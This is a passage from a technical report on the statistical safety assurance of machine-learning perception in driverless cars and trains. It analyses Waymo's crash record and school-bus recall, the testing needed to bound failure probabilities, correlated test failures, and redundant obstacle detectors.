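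Nearly nine-tenths of the bound comes from the crowded scenes, although the detector did slightly better there. It missed the car in three of the 67 frames, but with so few frames the true miss rate could be much higher. If the measured miss rates replaced the upper bounds, the final figure would be about 170 times lower. However, the approximation that Salay and colleagues used for the confidence interval works poorly with only three misses. An exact method puts the upper bound for crowded scenes near 15%, which would raise the final figure about sixteenfold.

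The calculation also treats each miss as independent of the last. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. If the detector always missed one kind of stationary car, and that kind made up one in 1,000 stationary cars, the misperception rate would be at least 0.001, ten times their bound.

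Even so, the template shows how much depends on the rest of the vehicle. Suppose another team changes the tracking software so that it drops a car after four missed frames instead of nine. Nine misses in an approach are then enough to be dangerous. At the 6.7% miss rate, nine misses are about 900 times as likely as 14, although the detector and its test results have not changed. The engineers who assemble the system's case have to notice that the change broke one of the assumptions made about the detector.

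Salay and colleagues give no value for the residual term. They suggest starting from a US classification of pre-crash situations, which covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, and basing the residual on the other 0.6%. But that classification describes crashes by human drivers, and Bloomfield and Rushby warn that such crashes may be poor models for the failures of an autonomous system.

### A skeleton case for a driverless taxi

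A company would need at least five kinds of evidence to show that its driverless taxi injures people less often than human drivers do on the same streets.

| Evidence | What it establishes | Whether it supplies a number |
|---|---|---|
| Component argument | The developers have managed the detector's known weaknesses, and it meets its allocated requirement under stated assumptions | A miss rate, if the requirement contains one |
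| Hazard analysis | Which behaviours of the taxi could injure someone, and what would prevent them | Not by itself; traffic data can supply the exposure |
| Architecture | Other parts of the taxi can catch a component's error before it causes harm | The share of errors caught, if someone has measured it |
| Scenario tests | The complete taxi copes with selected situations | A success rate for those situations |
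| Operating record | How often the taxi has been in crashes that injured people | A rate per mile, with an interval |

The hazard analysis determines what the other evidence has to cover. If it omits a behaviour, nobody will allocate a requirement to prevent it, and a tester may never think to provoke it. The analysis should also cover harms other than collisions. Bloomfield and Rushby mention dozens of reports of robotaxis getting in the way of emergency services in San Francisco. This can lead to injuries that never appear in the taxis' crash statistics.

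Bloomfield and Rushby recommend surrounding the learned parts with simpler guards. This works well for a drone that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace, since conventional navigation equipment can detect when it is about to leave and take over the controls. Engineers can then make a strong case for its safety without knowing how often its learned software errs. A taxi is harder to guard because the guard also has to recognise other road users, which usually takes machine learning. A simple emergency brake can avoid some forward collisions, but one US classification of accidents has 37 categories. Under the whole-system view, the company may therefore still have to estimate how often a learned component fails. Multiplying a guard's failure rate by the detector's also requires care, since both may fail in the same conditions.

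Scenario tests can supply one of the missing factors in the template. Salay and colleagues suggest simulating randomly chosen approaches, inserting the harmful pattern of misses, and counting how many end in a crash. The result applies to ordinary driving only if the approaches are chosen at random, which SMIRK's 25 encounters were not.

The first four kinds of evidence can justify letting the taxi onto the road, and with enough assumptions they can be used to predict its injury rate. The operating record measures that rate directly, including injuries from hazards that nobody listed.

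### Waymo's crash record

The strongest measurements so far come from the robotaxi company Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. About a third of those miles were in Phoenix and another 30% in the San Francisco Bay Area, with the rest in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo did the analysis itself, using the crash reports that US regulators require, and it publishes data so that others can check the results. The table gives crashes per million miles. The intervals are calculated from the crash counts implied by Waymo's figures (about 3, 80 and 183), using the exact Poisson method, as Waymo does.

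| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference | 95% interval for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | 0.002 to 0.032 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | 0.23 to 0.37 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 0.58 to 0.78 |

All three intervals lie far below the benchmark, so chance does not plausibly explain the difference, but an unfair benchmark could. Waymo bases the benchmark on police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles on similar types of road, excluding freeways, and adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For crashes with any injury, it also raises the human rate because an estimated 32% of such crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. Waymo makes no such correction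 for the other two outcomes, so those comparisons probably favour the human drivers.

The counts include every crash involving a Waymo car, whoever was at fault. The reduction is greatest in crashes between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes compared with an expected 404. It is much smaller in rear-end crashes, where they had 88 compared with an expected 169. A driverless car has less control over whether someone runs into the back of it, so its injury rate depends partly on how other people drive.

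The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, independently compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers, using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). These rates count crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police, a standard that the researchers judged only 22% of 736 reported crashes of automated vehicles to meet. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* adds that Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, close to the company's own figure. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.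 The institute could calculate these rates only because Waymo volunteers its mileage, which other companies need not disclose.

Both analyses apply to the places where the cars have driven. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have noted that the cars are restricted to urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The distance driven is also still short for estimating the rate of deaths. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles used in the earlier example, human drivers would be expected to cause only about three deaths over that distance.

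### The stopped school buses

While Waymo was accumulating this record, its cars began driving past school buses that had stopped for children. US drivers generally have to wait while a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign. Waymo described what went wrong in a report to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025).

Waymo's software had long included features to keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped or was stopping for a bus as being in the way, and the car drove on. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known case occurred on 22 September. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records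 that the regulator opened an investigation on 17 October because of media reports. Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November, and on 2 December it decided to recall the software in 3,067 vehicles, all of which it had already updated.

Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the behaviour and said that no collisions had resulted. Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passings since the start of the school year, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). In a letter quoted by Government Technology, the Austin school district described one car that passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

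None of these incidents affected the crash rates in the table, because no one was hit. Even if each of the 19 passings had carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring a child, the expected number of injuries would have been about 0.02, compared with about 183 injury crashes in Waymo's whole record. A car can therefore be much safer than human drivers on average while repeatedly breaking a rule that protects children. A regulator who sets only an average target would have no reason to object, but one who also wants every serious hazard under control would. Showing that the hazards are under control requires the hazard analysis and the component argument as well as the crash record.

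Better recognition of buses would probably not have prevented the problem either, because the cars usually recognised the bus well enough to slow down or stop. The fault came from how a new prediction method interacted with an older feature, which is close to what Bloomfield and Rushby mean by a system failure.

On 12 January 2026, after the correction, another Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigators, the car asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. A safety case limited to the car and its software would have missed this failure, because the remote assistant made the mistake.

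### Evidence that comes after deployment

The main objection to relying on such records is that they become available only after the public has borne the risk, and they describe software that has since changed. Waymo's 271.3 million miles cover many software versions. In May 2025 it recalled 1,212 vehicles over software from before 7 November 2024 because the cars might hit barriers in the road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). In May 2026 it paused its freeway service to improve how the cars handle construction sites, according to Arizona Daily Star's *Data*. Someone deciding whether to approve next month's version has only the record of earlier versions. Waymo calls the crash data "retrospective validation" and says that it judges readiness through its safety case.

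Defenders of the whole-system view reply that a company can release software in stages and monitor it closely. Bloomfield and Rushby apply the reasoning already described for new aircraft, in which each period of service supports confidence in the next. In their example, if assessors are 95% sure beforehand that a system has no faults, 10,000 hours without a failure can support confidence in the next 100,000. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, objects to this approach when it rests only on tests and accumulated experience. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, and concede that even when the prior confidence is justified, the first users face more risk than later ones. They consider this ethical because the estimated risk is tolerable from the start. That defence depends on the assessors' initial 95% confidence, which is hard to justify for a car whose perception relies on machine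 learning.

The size of the first stage matters too. In an earlier update, Waymo said its cars were driving over 4 million miles a week. To show with 95% confidence that a new version causes fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, whose benchmark rate is 0.21 per million miles, Waymo would need about 14 million miles without such a crash. The whole fleet would cover that in under four weeks, but a first stage of 5% of the fleet would take well over a year. For deaths, even the whole fleet would need about 69 weeks to drive the 275 million miles in the earlier example, and Waymo would probably have replaced the version by then.

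Monitoring can give an earlier warning if it counts events that are more common than injuries. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend safety performance indicators, which measure whether the smaller claims in a safety case still hold. For example, a company might claim that its car keeps a metre away from pedestrians, and then count how often it comes closer. Frequent violations would suggest, before anyone is hurt, that a sensor is dirty or that part of the safety case is wrong. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, has extensive requirements for such indicators.

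The school-bus case gives the reply some support. Waymo's monitoring detected the 22 September event, its engineers found the cause in October after noticing that such events were becoming more frequent, and the whole fleet had the correction eight weeks after the first event. But the cars were carrying passengers past school buses in the meantime, and the significance of the first event became clear only later. The January incident also shows that the count must continue after a correction and include the remote staff, because an indicator that tracked only the software fault would have returned to zero in November.

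## Whether testing can support small failure probabilities in operation

A developer without a crash record like Waymo's must rely on tests to support a claim, before release, that the failure probability is small. The claim depends on whether the team can run enough tests and whether the test inputs resemble those the component will receive in use.

### Three divided by the number of tests

Suppose a component fails on a random demand with probability *p*, and the demands are independent. It gets through *n* demands without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is still plausible after a clean test, at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05:

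(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ *n* ≈ 3/*n*.

A component with a failure probability above 3/*n* would have less than a 5% chance of passing *n* independent tests without a failure. So 300 tests without a failure support an upper bound of 1 in 100 on the failure probability, and 3,000 support 1 in 1,000. Lowering the bound by another factor of ten takes ten times as many tests.

Failures make the bound worse: one failure raises the 3 to 4.7, and ten raise it to 17. Even a component whose true failure probability is a tenth of the target has only about a 74% chance of completing the 3/*p* demands without a failure.

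For a function that runs continuously, *n* can be the number of hours. Supporting a bound of 10⁻⁹ per hour then requires three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would need about 340 years, and they would all have to run the same version of the software.

### The limits described in 1993

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli, two engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, argued that statistical methods cannot establish such small failure probabilities for life-critical software. They considered targets of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for missions lasting one to ten hours. Even the easiest target, 10⁻⁷ over one hour, requires 30 million hours of testing without a failure, or about 3,400 years.

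Butler and Finelli also examined two possible ways around the problem. Reliability growth models extrapolate from the lengthening gaps between failures as programmers remove faults, but they found that these models need excessive testing too. An analyst can check the extrapolation only against failures that have happened, and near 10⁻⁹ per hour there are almost none. They rejected fault-tolerant software, which runs several separately programmed versions, for a similar reason. Its reliability estimates depend on the versions failing independently, and showing independence at such low failure rates is as hard as the original problem.

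Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion. The trigger, as they recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), was a requirement of less than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour or per cycle for some safety-critical systems. One of their arguments concerns an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and treats every rate as equally likely. After *t* hours without a failure, this observer's chance of seeing another *s* clean hours is

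*t* ÷ (*t* + *s*).

A program that has run for a year without failing has only an even chance of lasting another year. For the chance of failure in the next hour to be 10⁻⁹, the program must already have run for a billion hours without failing. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that evidence about design and development could be added to test results, but thought the gain would fall well short of what was needed.

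These arguments concern the difficulty of demonstrating reliability in advance. An airliner's software may well fail less than once in a billion hours, and decades of service may eventually give good evidence of it. Standards reflect the same difficulty. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at integrity level 4, while another part warns that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

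In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND used the same calculation to estimate that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they match human drivers. The figure is 3 divided by the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

That is the shortest version of the test, since it assumes no deaths and can show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. If the cars' death rate equals the human one, measuring it to within 20%, also at 95% confidence, would take about 8.8 billion miles, in which about 96 people would die. More common events need much less driving. At the human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's benchmark, 800,000 miles without an injury crash would be enough.

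### Why video frames are not separate tests

A video camera that takes ten images a second produces 300,000 in a little over eight hours. If those images were independent tests, 300,000 without a failure would support a bound of 1 in 100,000.

But the formula assumes independent demands. If each person on the track is in view for ten seconds, the 300,000 images show 3,000 people, a hundred images each. Each person's images share the same coat, posture, background and light. If the detector detects each person in all of their images or in none, the test contains only 3,000 independent trials, and the bound is 1 in 1,000. If its errors vary from one image to the next, the footage counts as more than 3,000 trials but probably far fewer than 300,000.

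Failures cluster in other software too. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lists several reasons from earlier research. Inputs tend to change gradually, so once they enter a region where the software fails, they may stay there for a while. A failure can corrupt the program's memory and cause more failures. Conditions can also get steadily harder, as when an aircraft flies into bad weather.

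Their model has two unknowns: *x*, the probability that any one test fails, and *λ*, the probability that a failure is followed by another. If *λ* equals *x*, the tests are independent. If it is larger, failures come in bursts. The chance of *n* clean tests is

(1 − *x*) × (1 − (1 − *λ*)*x* ÷ (1 − *x*))ⁿ⁻¹.

Suppose a detector fails on 1 image in 1,000. If the images are independent, it has a 5% chance of processing 3,000 of them without a failure, so a clean result is good evidence that a detector's failure rate is lower than that. Now let *λ* be 0.99, so that failures come in bursts of 100 images on average. The detector still fails on 1 image in 1,000 but has a 97% chance of a clean result, so a clean result is almost no evidence of a lower failure rate. The developers would need about 300,000 clean images to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence.

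Nobody knows *λ* before the test, so Salako and Zhao use conservative Bayesian inference to examine the effect of slight doubts about independence. In one example, the software passes 100,000 tests without a failure. The 99% upper bound on the failure probability is 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ if the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, but 0.1 if the assessor gives a 0.35% chance to failures being positively correlated. Salako and Zhao describe this as a difference of four orders of magnitude, but the ratio is about 2,000, which is nearer three.

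Such a small doubt matters because in the extreme case, *λ* = 1, the software either passes every test or fails every test. If such software has a failure probability of 10%, it has a 90% chance of a clean result, however long the test lasts. Software with a true failure probability of 10⁻⁵ has only a 37% chance of passing 100,000 independent tests. After a clean result, an assessor who began 70% sure that the software was this good is left with a weight of 0.7 × 0.37, or 0.26, while the 0.35% doubt keeps nearly all its weight. The doubt is then more than 1% of the total, too much for a claim at 99% confidence.

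As failure-free testing continues, confidence rises at first and then falls, because good software becomes less and less likely to have produced such a long clean record. Confidence doesn't fall if the software might be free of faults, but this exception doesn't apply to an image classifier that has made mistakes.

A few failures can help, because a test that contains both successes and failures rules out *λ* = 1. Confidence can then eventually approach certainty with enough further successes, but the test must be much longer, particularly if two failures occurred in a row.

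An assessor who can show that bursts of failures are short has good grounds to exclude the extreme case. A camera's misses, for example, end when the person walks out of view. But Salako and Zhao also mention more ordinary causes of a long clean run. The test cases may all have been easy, or the equipment that checks the answers may have failed to detect the errors. Both are quite possible for a learned component, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal either.

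The simplest remedy is to count each encounter as one trial and to sample encounters from different days and places, because 3,000 people filmed on one foggy morning are a worse sample than 3,000 filmed over a year.

### Weighting each input by how often it occurs

A large set of independent tests can still give the wrong answer if it contains the wrong mixture of inputs. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, address this by making the operational profile part of the calculation. They want the probability that a classifier gets the next random input wrong, and they estimate it in four steps:

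1. Divide all possible inputs into small cells, so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct label.
2. Estimate how often inputs from each cell occur in use.
3. Make many slightly altered inputs within each cell and count how many the classifier gets wrong.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its share of use, and add up the results.

The probability of misclassification is Σ *wᵢeᵢ*, where *wᵢ* is the share of use in cell *i* and *eᵢ* is the error rate in that cell. The following invented example for the train's camera has only three cells, with 1,000 altered images in each.

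| Cell | Share of use | Errors in 1,000 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person standing, daylight | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Person standing, rain | 0.09 | 2 | 0.00018 |
| Person crouching, dusk | 0.01 | 150 | 0.00150 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.00168 |

Real cells would be far narrower, each covering only small changes to a single image. The total is about 1 in 600, and nearly nine-tenths of it comes from the cell that makes up 1% of use. A test with equal numbers from each cell would give an error rate of about 5%, thirty times too high. If crouching people became five times as common on the line and the daylight cell's share fell to match, the total would rise to about 1 in 130 without any change to the camera.

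A thousand error-free trials in the daylight cell are still consistent with an error rate of up to 0.003. Weighted by the cell's 90% share of use, that rate would contribute 0.0027, which is more than the whole estimate. Dong and colleagues' uncertainty formula calculates a cell's variance from the errors found in it, so a cell with no errors adds nothing to the uncertainty, even if it covers most of the use. In the example, their method would give a 95% upper bound of about 0.0020. An assessor should be wary of any bound built from many cells in which the tester found no errors.

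Dong and colleagues try the method on a data set that Siemens Mobility published as a challenge, in which points in a square belong to two classes. This appears to be the problem that Braband and Schäbe left open. Dong and colleagues divide the square into 62,500 cells. They also apply the method to two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object). For each collection they use two networks, one trained normally and one given adversarial training, which uses images altered to provoke mistakes.

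| Classifier | Error rate on test data | Estimated misclassification per random input |
|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| MNIST, normal training | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, normal training | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.28% | 9.7% |

Dong and colleagues regard their estimates as more informative than test error because the estimates account for both robustness and use. But if the test data are a fair sample of use, test error already estimates the same probability, and the two figures should roughly agree. For the normally trained MNIST network, the new estimate is fifty times lower than the test error, and for the normally trained CIFAR-10 network it is nearly four times higher.

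Several features of the method could explain the gap. In cells that contain no data, the method takes the classifier's own majority output as the correct label, so a consistent error counts as a right answer. The MNIST assessment used 70,000 samples, the size of the entire collection, so it probably included many of the 60,000 training images. The altered photographs may also contain kinds of noise that no real camera produces. Without a comparison with failures in later use, there is little reason to prefer the new figures to the plain test error.

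### Seven assumptions and two vehicles

Dong and colleagues are unusually open about what their estimate depends on. They list seven assumptions:

1. Inputs with different correct labels are always some minimum distance apart, and the existing data show how far.
2. The data set represents real use.
3. All inputs in a small enough cell have the same correct label.
4. The classifier does better than random guessing in every cell.
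5. Inputs within a cell are all equally likely.
6. The estimates for different cells are independent.
7. For images, nearly all the uncertainty comes from examining only a sample of the cells, so doubt about the profile and about each cell's error rate is negligible.

The second assumption is the most important, and Dong and colleagues say that it may not hold, because developers usually collect training data in balanced proportions so that the model learns every category. They suggest reweighting the data using expert knowledge or records of similar products, and updating the profile during operation. This is easier because nobody has to label the images to find out how often each kind occurs. But the seventh assumption leaves uncertainty about the profile out of the final bound, so a developer could report a narrow interval around a figure whose weights are largely guesswork.

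The profile is particularly hard to estimate for images, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. In the underwater study, each image consists of 196,608 numbers, which Dong and colleagues compress to eight before estimating how often each kind of image occurs. Anything the eight numbers leave out, such as a faint shadow or a scratch on the lens, does not affect the weights, though it may affect whether the detector works.

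The underwater vehicle is simulated. It must follow a path around a tank, recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its docking cage, and keep a safe distance from them. Dong and colleagues trace the hazards with a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure. They suggest basing the safety target on the performance of human divers and remote operators, but found too little data on that performance to set one. The ground vehicle is a real robot that recognises five traffic signs. Both vehicles use the same type of detector, and the table gives its average precision on test data, where 1 is perfect.

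| Vehicle and object | Normal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Underwater, average of six objects | 0.917 | 0.854 |
| Underwater, docking cage | 0.911 | 0.715 |
| Ground, average of five signs | 0.988 | 0.801 |
| Ground, stop sign | 0.995 | 0.791 |
| Ground, one-way sign | 0.990 | 0.520 |

Judged on precision alone, normal training was better for both vehicles. For the underwater vehicle, however, the estimated misclassification rate was lower after adversarial training, because the detector coped better with small changes to the images. For the ground vehicle, Dong and colleagues conclude that adversarial training reduced precision so much that it might have harmed reliability. The method can therefore help a team compare two versions of a detector. Dong and colleagues plot the misclassification rates as curves that settle as the sample grows, but do not check them against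 failures on later missions. That check would be the most useful next step.

A further experiment compares the method with simple random sampling on a decision tree that predicts how severe COVID-19 will be in patients with cancer. With 100,000 random samples, the two estimates agree. The agreement supports the method's arithmetic, but both estimates rely on an assumed distribution of patients.

The estimate also covers only part of what a detector does. Dong and colleagues divide the job into classifying an object, locating it, detecting it in time and tracking it afterwards. They argue only for classification and leave the claims about the other three for future work. Consecutive frames are not independent, so they count only the first image of each object in order to treat the inputs as independent. This leaves out how the detector handles later images. A detector that recognises a pedestrian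 in the first image and loses her in the next twenty would count as correct, and the Uber crash in Arizona involved this kind of gap.

### A budget of one in a billion for an emergency brake

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, proposed that regulators should require a statistical certificate before anyone deploys a high-risk AI system. A public authority would first set the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions it applies to. The developer would then test the system and have to show that an upper bound on its failure probability is within that limit. Separating the political decision from the measurement is sensible, and it would force somebody to state an acceptable failure probability, which current laws leave out.

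Their example is the camera network of an automatic emergency brake, with a limit of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour taken from aviation. They divide this budget among three causes of failure: glare, scratches on the lens, and electronic noise from an ageing sensor. The limit for each cause depends on how often it occurs. They don't give the shares, so this report assumes, for illustration, that each cause receives a third of the budget, and that glare is present 1% of the time, scratches 0.1% and noise always.

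| Cause | Share of time present | Limit per hour when present | Clean hours needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 1% | 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 90 million |
| Scratches | 0.1% | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 9 million |
| Noise | 100% | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9 billion |

Dividing the budget relaxes the limits for rare conditions. But noise is always present, so its limit is stricter than the original one, and testing to that limit takes about a million years. The estimated shares of time also need justification.

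Levy and Perl do not propose to wait for failures on the road. Their software makes many altered copies of each test image and records how confident the network is in its best wrong answer. It then fits a bell curve to these scores and reads off the probability that a wrong answer wins. Finally, it averages the results over many images and adds a margin for chance, calculated with Hoeffding's inequality. For a margin *m* at 99% confidence, the number of images required is

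*n* = ln(100) ÷ (2*m*²).

Levy and Perl point out that a developer can calculate this number in advance for a limit of 10⁻⁹, but they do not do the calculation. The result is 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take 73,000 years to test at a million images a second. With a more practical test of a million images, the margin alone would be 0.0015, so even a result of no failures could not support a bound below that. They acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, but a less conservative method, counting failures directly, would still require 4.6 billion independent trials without a failure.

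The bell curve is meant to avoid such numbers by inferring rare failures from common scores. A probability of 10⁻⁹ lies six standard deviations from the centre, where a sample of a few thousand contains no data. A slightly different curve (Student's *t* with 30 degrees of freedom) is hard to tell from a bell curve in a sample of a thousand, but it makes results that far out about 400 times as likely. In the comparisons with exact answers that Levy and Perl cite, the method was very accurate by ordinary standards. For one language model it estimated 94.44% robustness when the true figure was 94.61%, but that error of 0.17 percentage points is more than a million times the limit for the brake.

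The procedure also starts with images that the network has classified correctly, so a network that misses one pedestrian in a hundred in unaltered images could pass, as long as small changes to the other ninety-nine images did not confuse it. The limit is per hour, while the test gives a probability per altered image. Converting between them would require the number of images per hour and the number of consecutive misses that would matter.

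Sampling therefore could not confirm this budget. Levy and Perl present the brake as a proof of concept, and report neither a sample size nor a measured failure probability. Their appeal to aviation is also weaker than it looks, because aircraft designers set 10⁻⁹ as a limit for catastrophic failures but don't test the software against it. With a limit of 1 in 100, the same procedure would need about 23,000 images for a margin of 0.01, and somewhat more to allow for the errors it finds. Such a certificate might be very useful for a system whose failures are not catastrophic.

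### When conditions change

Every figure so far depends on the assumption that operating conditions resemble test conditions. Levy and Perl accept that the certified failure rate becomes invalid as soon as the real environment differs materially from the tested one. How much worse the component then performs depends on the change, and the available measurements of this decline vary widely.

Small changes in conditions can substantially change how often a component fails. The normally trained CIFAR-10 network misclassified 8.5% of the test photographs, but its estimated error rate was 31.5% when random alterations too small to change the correct label were included. SMIRK's detector missed one of its two simulated pedestrians about thirty times as often as the other. Levy and Perl cite 2025 work by Gabriel Stanovsky and colleagues, in which leading language models switched between refusing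 and answering harmful requests in 5–20% of cases after minor changes of wording. These comparisons involve artificial noise, a simulator and text, so none gives a factor that an engineer could apply to a camera on a railway. They do suggest that an allowance of a few per cent for changed conditions would be too small.

Operating conditions that were left out of testing can raise the failure probability well above the tested bound, even if they are rare. Suppose a component has passed three million representative demands, which supports a bound of 10⁻⁶. If 1 demand in 10,000 now comes from conditions that the test left out, and the component fails on a tenth of those, they add 10⁻⁵ to its failure probability, which is ten times the tested bound. Testing another three million demands from the original conditions would not reveal these failures.

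Dong and colleagues recommend monitoring the profile during operation and recalculating when it changes. This works well if the mix of familiar conditions changes, since the developers already know the error rate in each cell and need only new weights. If an unfamiliar condition appears, monitoring may detect the change, but someone must still collect and label new images to find out how often the component fails on them.

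### Which failure probabilities are within reach

The practical limit depends heavily on how often the component has to do its job. In the earlier examples, each of the thousand trains meets an obstacle once in 10,000 hours, which comes to 500 obstacles a year across the fleet. The fleet of 100,000 cars meets a million stop signs a day. The table shows how long each fleet would take to collect enough failure-free demands, assuming that the demands are independent and that someone can tell whether the component was right.

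| Bound at 95% confidence | Clean demands | Obstacles, 1,000 trains | Stop signs, 100,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 300 | 7 months | under a minute |
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 6 years | 4 minutes |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 60 years | 43 minutes |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 600 years | 7 hours |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 6,000 years | 3 days |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 6 million years | 8 years |

For most learned components, bounds of 10⁻² and 10⁻³ are realistic, as is 10⁻⁴ if the developers can gather tens of thousands of separate encounters in the right proportions. The train's developers would have to stage most of their obstacles, because so few occur on the line. They could easily stage 3,000, but even a bound of 10⁻³ would then depend partly on their judgement of which obstacles occur and how often.

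Bounds of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ are possible only where demands are plentiful, as with stop signs. The main obstacles are then checking the recogniser's answers and accounting for changes in conditions, rather than the number of demands. Each encounter needs a reference answer from a source other than the recogniser. A person who spends five seconds on each would need about 4,200 hours to label three million encounters. These reference answers must be wrong less than once in a million, or the errors in checking will outnumber the failures. The mixture of signs, weather and roads must also stay the same to within about one part in a million, or the developers must know how the component performs on whatever has changed, and few teams could show either.

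Testing cannot support a claimed failure probability of 10⁻⁷ or lower before release. A company with a very large fleet might manage the eight years of testing in the last row, but only if the software stayed the same throughout and people checked three billion answers. If a railway wants a hazard rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour from a camera with a tested miss rate of 10⁻³, the remaining factor of a million has to come from the rarity of obstacles and from other equipment that catches the camera's misses.

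## Whether component figures can be combined into a system hazard rate

A railway could try to gain part of that factor of a million by adding a second detector. If each detector misses one obstacle in 1,000 and the misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle one time in a million. A team can test a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 with a few thousand staged obstacles, so testing each detector separately seems to support a figure that would take three million obstacles to test directly.

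Redundancy could greatly reduce the amount of test data needed. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) estimates how many labelled images are needed to prove directly that a car's perception software is safer than human drivers. Under its most favourable assumptions, the number is 1.5 trillion. This falls to about 52 million with two independent networks, either of which can detect the danger, and to about 1.5 million with three. But if the errors of two networks have a correlation of just 0.01, the 52 million becomes 37 billion.

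### A freight train with six channels

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) combine component figures into a system hazard rate for an obstacle detector on driverless freight trains that travel at up to 120 km/h. The hazard is that the detector reports a clear track when an obstacle is present. They accept a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, which corresponds to integrity level 3, because a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision.

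The basic unit is a module with two channels, each with its own camera. One channel uses a neural network and the other preferably uses conventional image processing. The module reports an obstacle if either channel does. Three modules feed a final voter, which brakes the train unless all three report a clear track. The system therefore misses an obstacle only if all six channels miss it or a voter fails.

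The assessment has five steps:

1. Draw a fault tree for one module, to find the combinations of faults that lead to a missed obstacle.
2. Estimate how often each channel misses an obstacle.
3. Test whether the module's two channels fail independently.
4. Build a probabilistic model of the module, including its sensors, communication links and voter, and calculate how often it misses an obstacle.
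5. Combine three modules and compare the result with the tolerable rate.

For the second step, Gleirscher and colleagues divide the images that a channel recognises as obstacles into groups, then draw random obstacle images from a large database until every group has appeared. If the channel overlooked a further group, enough extra draws would probably produce a member of it, so a long run without one suggests that any such group is rare. They offer this as an alternative to counting misses in a very large sample, but it seems to save few draws, because a group that makes up a share *p* of obstacles still takes about 3/*p* draws to find with 95% probability.

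Instead of applying the test to a real detector, they assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles, noting that published reports suggest no channel today misses fewer than 2%. They also assume that a train meets an obstacle, or receives badly degraded images, twice a day. They derive the hourly rates from these figures.

| | Chance of a miss per demand | Hazard rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.04 | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
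| One module (two channels) | 0.0016 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Three modules | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Tolerable | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ |

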